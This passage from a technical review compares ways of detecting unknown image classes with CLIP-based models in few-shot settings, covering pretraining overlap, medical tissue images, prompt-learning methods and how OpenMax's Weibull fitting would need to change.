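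The overlap is even more direct in Dong and colleagues' experiments. ImageNet-21k contains the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the network had already trained on labelled pictures of every class it was supposed to learn from two examples. Meta-learned networks usually lack this advantage.

The results still have some use, because many unknown inputs in practice will be ordinary things that people photograph and name, and a detector may as well use what the model has learned about them. But the tests provide little evidence about a new product, an undescribed species or anything else that is rare on the web. CLIP did worst of the three pretrained models in the dwarf-statue test, where class names would give it no useful information.

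Medical images are another hard case. In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) tested two medical versions of CLIP on tissue images that differed from the known ones in category or in how laboratories had produced them. With one model, a method combining image features with similarities to prompts reached an AUROC of 87.5%, far above that of scores based on confidence alone. With the other, a distance that used only image features outperformed the combined method. Both methods used 1,815 unlabelled known images for calibration, so this was not a few-shot test.

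### A thousand classes and five classes

A 16-shot ImageNet task has 16,000 labelled images and a one-shot version has 1,000, while a five-way one-shot task has only five. CoOp and LoCoOp use all their images to train one shared set of prompt vectors, so their one-shot results are weak evidence about learning from five images. GP-Adapter's image model treats each class separately, so its results are probably a better guide, and they show no clear gain below eight images per class.

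When there are few known classes, their names alone can be enough to detect unknown inputs. Li and colleagues tested ten ImageNet classes as known and 20 similar ones as unknown. The original CLIP reached an AUROC of 98.9% and a false-positive rate (the share of unknown inputs accepted as known) of 5.6%. LoCoOp's training lowered the AUROC to 92.8% and raised the false-positive rate to 28.2%. On the same pair of datasets, MM-Log reached an AUROC of 99.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

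These figures are far above the roughly 74% that the best meta-learned methods reach with one example per class, but the comparison is unfair in both directions. CLIP was trained on vastly more images and was given the class names, while the meta-learned networks were trained on the same kind of tasks used in the test. None of these CLIP studies uses the standard five-way tasks.

### OpenMax and CLIP

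None of these studies report results for OpenMax, so there is no direct evidence of how it would perform on CLIP's outputs. Dong and colleagues compare six scores, including maximum softmax, maximum logit and distance to the nearest labelled pictures. The CLIP studies mostly compare their methods with MCM and with one another.

OpenMax would probably need changes to work with these models. An image's similarities to different prompts tend to be positive and close together, so the classes ranked below the top one also have large logits. As in the earlier ten-class example, these classes could add enough to the unknown logit that OpenMax rejects even a typical pug.

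OpenMax would also have at most 16 distances per class for its Weibull fit, fewer than the 20 that Bendale and Boult used for the tail alone. GP-Adapter avoids estimating a tail by fixing the curve's general shape in advance and choosing only its width from the labelled pictures. OpenMax could do the same, or fit one curve to the distances from all 1,000 classes, though it would then lose the separate calibration for each class.
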